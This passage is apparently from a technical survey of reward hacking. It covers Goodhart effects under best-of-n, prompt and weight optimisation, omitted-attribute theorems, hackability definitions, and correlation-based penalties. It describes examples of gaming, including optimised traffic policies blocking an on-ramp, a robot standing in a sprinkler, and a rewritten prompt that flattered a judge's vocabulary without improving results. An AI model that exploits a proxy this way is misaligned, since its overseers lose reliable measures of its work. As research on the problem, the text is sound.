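Both studies find that best-of-n with the small OASST model lowers accuracy on GSM8K and that pessimism prevents this. They disagree about the Llama model on MMLU, where best-of-n gains 25 per cent in one study and loses 13 per cent in the other. Halving n seems unlikely to explain such a large gap, so differences in prompting, sampling or grading probably matter too. Until someone explains the gap, the figures are weak evidence about which reward models are safe to search against.

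### Weights, selection and prompts

Developers can also search by training the model's weights or rewriting its prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares both methods with selection in an exact example that has five outputs and two flawed reward models.

| Output | Reference probability | True utility | Score, rare outputs overrated | Score, common output overrated |
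|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The softened policy represents weight training, and a restricted family of policies represents prompts. Policies in this family can shift probability only along one fixed direction, and only up to a limit. The reference policy has an expected true utility of 0.31.

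When û overrates the rare outputs, best-of-n reaches 0.68 at n = 8, then falls to 0.29 at n = 100 and 0.10 at n = 1,000. The softened policy peaks at 0.67 and falls to 0.40 at τ = 0.05. The prompt family ends at 0.60 because it can't concentrate on output e. When û overrates the common output, best-of-n is worse from the start, with 0.18 at n = 2, and the restricted prompt family falls to 0.04, so limiting the search offers little protection against an error close to the search's starting point.

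Distance from the reference policy therefore doesn't rank the methods by risk. If the errors lie in an interval of width W, a policy with divergence K can raise the average error by at most W·√(K/2). That average can never rise by more than W, so for best-of-n the bound is uninformative from n = 20 onwards. Wahi proves that if one method can produce every policy a second can, the first method's worst possible overestimate is at least as large as the second's. However, a particular search may never find the policy with that overestimate.

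The example involves no language models, and the evidence from real prompts isn't a controlled comparison. In a production system that Wahi describes, an automatic change to a prompt raised a judge model's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. In experiments that Wahi cites, Liu, Mou and colleagues found that reinforcement learning was better at discovering loopholes than methods that don't change the weights. Wahi warns against generalising from the largest gap they found, a factor of 25, because it comes from a single example about social-media engagement.

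## Approximations that leave something out

Many of the errors discussed so far shrink when the analyst collects more data or tests more options, but the error from leaving out something that affects u does not. If the clinic survey has no question about flooding, surveying ten times as many people makes the scores more precise but no more informative about floods.

In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but said the figures were not robust. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. If a scorer checks only the result, a model that passes without doing the intended work gets a longer estimated horizon unless the evaluators count those runs as failures.

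### Attributes that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) represents the state of the world as a list of attributes. A person's utility u rises with each attribute. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states s are possible, and C also rises with each attribute, so once the constraint binds, one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute has a minimum value. The person gives a machine a proxy utility function û that rises with some attributes and ignores the rest. The machine moves continuously through feasible states until û approaches its highest possible value.

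If the state converges, every attribute that û ignores ends at its minimum, because otherwise the machine could lower it further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that û counts.

This need not be bad, because the floor may be tolerable or the counted attributes may be worth more. By the main theorem, it is bad if, for every level of utility, the feasible states that reach that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. The machine then ends up with utility below any given level if the floor of an ignored attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary, because if it fails, the machine can fully optimise some partial proxy while true utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

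The condition typically holds when each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility or uses more resources than the last. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained per extra unit of resources used.

### A platform with two attributes

Their illustration is a content platform that cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. A version with two attributes, revenue r and well-being w, is enough to show the effect. Let the constraint be r + w ≤ 10 and the true utility

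u = −2^(−r) − 2^(−w),

so each extra unit of an attribute halves the harm from its shortage. The proxy is û = r, and the platform starts with r = 2 and w = 8.

| Revenue r | Well-being w | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.25 |
| 10 | 0 | −1 |
| 15 | −5 | −32 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

Pursuing revenue helps at first, because the platform lacks revenue, but does harm beyond r = 5. If well-being can't fall below 0, utility ends at −1. With a floor of −10, it ends at −1,024, and without a floor it falls without limit. The proxy measures revenue perfectly throughout, so measuring revenue better wouldn't change these results.

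This result depends on diminishing returns. If the true utility were r + w, trading well-being for revenue would keep utility at 10 however much was traded. If it were 2r + w, maximising revenue would be the right policy.

In the original example with four attributes, the loss is bounded. The utility is the sum of the attributes, the sum of their squares can be at most 100, and û includes only two of them. Lowering an attribute below zero uses up resources instead of freeing them, which breaks the model's assumption that C rises with each attribute. The machine therefore ends with about 7.07 of each included attribute and none of the others. True utility is then 14.1, out of a possible 20, which is a loss only if the platform started above 14.1.

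### Remedies and what they assume

One remedy is to hold the ignored attributes at their starting values. If û equals u with those values filled in, the two functions agree on every state the machine can reach, so any gain in û is an equal gain in u. On the two-attribute platform, this prevents both the collapse and the improvement, because revenue can't rise above 2 with w fixed at 8. The method is more useful when û counts several attributes that the machine can trade against one another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to keep a machine from changing a large set of unlisted attributes.

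Another remedy is to let the person revise û at regular intervals or switch the machine off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the machine might destroy a huge amount of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue before the first revision. The only safe instruction is then to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient machine, which lowers the attributes û ignores only as far as needed to raise the ones it counts. Under this assumption, if û counts the attributes with the highest sensitivities, any sufficiently small change that raises û also raises u. On the platform, the person would count revenue until both attributes reached 5, then stop.

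Combining the remedies gives a stronger result. At each stage, û includes only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the machine holds the rest fixed. If u is concave and C is convex, this process converges to the best feasible state.

All of this requires the person to see every attribute, including those that û omits, and to know how much each currently matters. But the platform's designers leave out community well-being because it is hard to measure. The machine must also change the world slowly enough for the person to react and not interfere with the revisions.

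A critic could also question the pessimistic theorem's assumptions that the machine pursues û to its limit and that lowering one attribute always allows others to be raised. The second assumption fails if unhappy users leave the platform, because revenue then falls along with well-being. Maximising revenue would then require protecting some well-being, even though û omits it.

### Rewards that never disagree

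Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether switching policies can increase value under û but decrease it under u. They call the reward functions u and û hackable on a set of policies if, for some two policies in the set, one has the higher value under u and the other has the higher value under û. Otherwise the reward functions are unhackable, even if û gives equal values to policies that differ under u.

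Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 under u. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom never reverses u's ranking of two combinations, but one that counts only the attic can, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

If the robot can also randomise, the first proxy fails too. A 0.6 chance of cleaning only the attic is worth 0.6 under both û and the true utility function, while cleaning only the kitchen is worth 0 under û but has a true value of 1.

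Skalse and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for large policy sets. They assume that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the policy set contains an open set, meaning some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable and neither gives every policy in the set the same value, they rank all the policies identically.

The proof uses visit counts, the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. A policy's value is linear in these counts. Inside an open set, small changes to the policy can move the counts in every direction the environment permits. Let g be the unit vector in the direction in which value under u rises fastest, and let ĝ be the same for û. If g and ĝ differ, moving in the direction g − ĝ raises the value under u and lowers it under û. An unhackable pair must therefore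 have g = ĝ, and because value is linear, the two functions then rank all policies the same way.

The theorem also applies if we consider only near-optimal policies, because for any positive slack, the set of these policies contains an open set.

### Finite policy sets and world models

With finitely many policies, an unhackable proxy can differ from u in a useful way, as the first cleaning proxy does. Skalse and colleagues stated that such a proxy always exists if at least two policies have different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by also requiring that the visit counts not all lie on one line.

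The proof changes u gradually into −u and stops at the first reward function that ties two policies with different values under u. No ranking has reversed by then, so this function and u are unhackable. The function is a useful proxy unless it ties all the policies, as it does when their visit counts lie on a line. In the simplest such case there are only two policies, and any other reward function ranks them as u does, in reverse or equally.

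The paper mainly studies a different approximation, in which the reward is exact but the agent's world model mispredicts the results of its actions. The earlier proof doesn't apply because value isn't linear in the predicted probabilities. A new proof compares how the values under the two world models change with the policy, and it covers rewards as a special case. On any policy set that contains an open set, two world models must rank some pair of policies in opposite orders unless they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. For finite policy sets, a counterexample shows that the conditions that guarantee a useful unhackable reward don't guarantee a useful unhackable world model.

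The paper also offers a more forgiving standard. Two world models are ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, each by a margin of more than ε. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the two models' predictions for the next state never differ by more than ν in total variation distance. With h = 1/(1 − γ), no policy's value then differs between the models by more than

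h − h/(1 + (h − 1)ν).

Two policies can be ranked in opposite orders, with both margins above ε, only if the value of at least one of them differs by more than ε, so that can't happen while this bound is at most ε. For ν = 0.001, the bound is 1 when h = 32.6 and 9 when h = 100, where the total reward can reach 100. The last step of the argument also applies to reward functions. If replacing u with û changes no policy's value by more than ε, then u and û never give two policies opposite rankings with both margins above ε.

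### Why agreement is stricter than acceptability

The requirement that u and û never disagree applies to every pair of policies, including those no search would find, and it counts a reversal worth a millionth the same as a disastrous one. Take the three responses with utilities 0, 6 and 10 and the estimate û = u²/10. u ranks the middle response above a coin flip between the worst and best responses, while û ranks it below. Both functions still have the same best option, so a maximiser of û has no regret. If û is within a small δ of u everywhere, the pair is usually hackable once random policies are available, but a maximiser of û loses at most 2δ in utility.

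Unhackability doesn't guarantee a good choice either. Under the first cleaning proxy, a robot that cleans the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen gets the highest possible score, yet its regret is 1 out of a possible 3.

Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, and suggest counting a reversal only if the true values differ by more than some ε. They still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". The theorem supports the claim about hackability but doesn't establish that optimizing such rewards is unsafe. Skalse and colleagues add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking in practice.

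### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a weaker standard. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

A high correlation between û and u gives little protection against a strong search. In the example with one overrated harmful response among 10,000, the correlation is 0.94, but a maximiser still picks the harmful one.

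Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that takes the search into account. Let a be a policy's gain over the reference policy in average proxy reward per step, and b its gain in true reward, each measured in standard deviations under the reference policy. Let χ² be the average of (density ratio − 1)² over the reference policy's visits, without the factor of one half used for pessimistic selection. Then

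b ≥ [a − √((1 − r²)·χ²)] / r.

This is because the standardised proxy equals r times the standardised true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with standard deviation √(1 − r²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing what the policy visits can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²)·χ²), so any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

This suggests maximising the proxy minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty applies to the states a policy reaches and the actions it takes there, whereas standard RLHF penalises changes in action probabilities. For a single response to a prompt the two coincide, but over many steps they can differ greatly. In a diabetes simulator, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference policy's actions while pushing glucose far outside the healthy range.

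Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in five environments:

- In traffic control, the proxy rewards average speed instead of short commutes, and the optimised cars block a motorway on-ramp.
- In pandemic policy, the proxy omits the political cost of lockdowns.
- In glucose monitoring, it puts the cost of insulin ahead of the patient's health.
- In RLHF, a small reward model stands in for a larger one.
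- In a grid world, a robot that should water tomatoes can stand in a sprinkler, where all of them look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds, with the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on visits | Trained on true reward |
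|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy did worse than the reference policy. The χ² penalty on visits made the largest difference for glucose, where the usual penalty brought no improvement. In the pandemic environment, the χ² penalty recovered only a ninth of the possible gain, and a KL penalty on visited states did better, at −10.24. In RLHF, the difference between the two penalties was within the variation between seeds.

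These are favourable conditions, because choosing the best penalty strength required the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that a developer couldn't do this. They train a policy for the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. In the same units, the worst case is

b = r·a − √((1 − r²)·(χ² − a²)).

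Since this is the exact minimum, it is never below the earlier bound. For r = 0.8, χ² = 1 and a = 0.8, the new bound guarantees a gain of 0.28 instead of 0.25. But both bounds are positive exactly when a exceeds √((1 − r²)·χ²), so they guarantee an improvement over the reference policy for the same policies.

In versions of the same five environments, Liu and colleagues report better worst-case rewards than the earlier method, with competitive true rewards. Their method optimises the worst case, so an advantage there is unsurprising. Their evaluation also excludes trajectories that reach states and actions the reference policy never visits, and separately reports how often policies reach them. The correlation does not constrain rewards for those states and actions, so the worst possible reward there has no lower bound.

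A second version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It gave the best results when the worst case used only those features. When the true reward depended on features missing from training, its performance declined, while the general version's declined only slightly.

### Repairing a proxy with comparisons

Penalties limit the damage from an omission without correcting it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the hand-written proxy and learn a correction to add to it. Their method repeats three steps:

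- Train a policy on the current corrected proxy.
- Ask which is better, a trajectory from this policy or one from a reference policy.
- Refit the correction to all the answers so far.

The method fits the correction with the usual Bradley–Terry loss plus two extra terms. The first keeps the correction near zero on trajectories that the original proxy ranked correctly. The second keeps it near zero on the preferred trajectory in each pair that the proxy ranked wrongly, so the method mostly lowers the scores of overrated behaviour. Both terms fade over time so that the method can still raise scores if the proxy's main fault is underrating good behaviour.

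Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in the traffic, pandemic, glucose and grid-world environments with three random seeds. In all four, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone and penalising departures from the reference policy. Except in traffic control, it was significantly better than each alternative after at least one round of comparisons. It remained competitive even when the reference policy was randomly initialised, which suggests that the reference policy is useful mainly as a contrast.

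The theoretical guarantee is weaker. Under strong assumptions, including error-free comparisons, a policy that stops changing between rounds is at least as good as the reference policy. In the glucose environment, optimising the repaired reward for longer eventually made the results worse, so the repair had left some errors that a stronger search could find.

The main limitation is that the judges were simulated. Their answers came from the true reward with random noise added, so they always took the omitted attribute into account. A person would have to notice that attribute, which may be hard in a glucose trajectory of 5,760 steps. If people overlook the attribute that the proxy omits, their comparisons can't correct the proxy.

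### Is human value fragile?

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a future shaped by goals that don't inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. He imagined a mind that has nearly all of our values but lacks boredom, and so fills the universe with repetitions of one highly optimised experience. He claimed that more than one omission could be this destructive, but not that every omission would be.

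Katja Grace questioned this in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She observed that the usual examples come from people who try to write values down and forget an entire component, like someone describing a face and forgetting the nostrils. A machine-learning system's imperfect idea of a face is usually still very face-like, and she expected learned values to be similarly close. She also doubted the assumption that one AI system would take over the world with its values fixed forever.

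Both sides talk about small errors, but the two-attribute platform shows how little that settles. Suppose well-being has a floor of −10. These are the results of maximising different proxies:

| Proxy û | Chosen r and w | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| r | 20 and −10 | −1,024 |
| r + 0.9w | 20 and −10 | −1,024 |
| −2^(−r) − 0.01·2^(−w) | 8.3 and 1.7 | −0.32 |
| u itself | 5 and 5 | −0.06 |

The third proxy does far better than the second, even though the second's weights are nearly right and the third gives well-being a hundredth of its true weight. The third does better because it preserves diminishing returns, so each further unit of well-being lost matters more as well-being runs out. Boredom similarly makes repetition less valuable in Yudkowsky's example. Without it, the best experience is worth as much the billionth time as the first.

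Here too, uniform error is a poor guide to how much a maximiser will lose. The third proxy overstates utility by up to 1,014 at the floor, but maximising it loses only 0.25. The average error over typical situations is no better a guide.

Grace's comparison with faces concerns typical cases, since a face generator produces images that resemble its training data, much as a reference policy produces ordinary responses. Searching all possible images for the one that a learned face detector scores highest instead favours images that the detector overrates. Her argument is therefore more persuasive for systems that sample or search weakly, and Yudkowsky's is more persuasive for an unrestricted maximiser.

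Her doubt about permanently fixed values matters whichever measure of error we use. On the platform, someone who notices the falling well-being at r = 8 and changes the proxy has lost about 0.19 from the peak and avoids the loss of more than 1,000.
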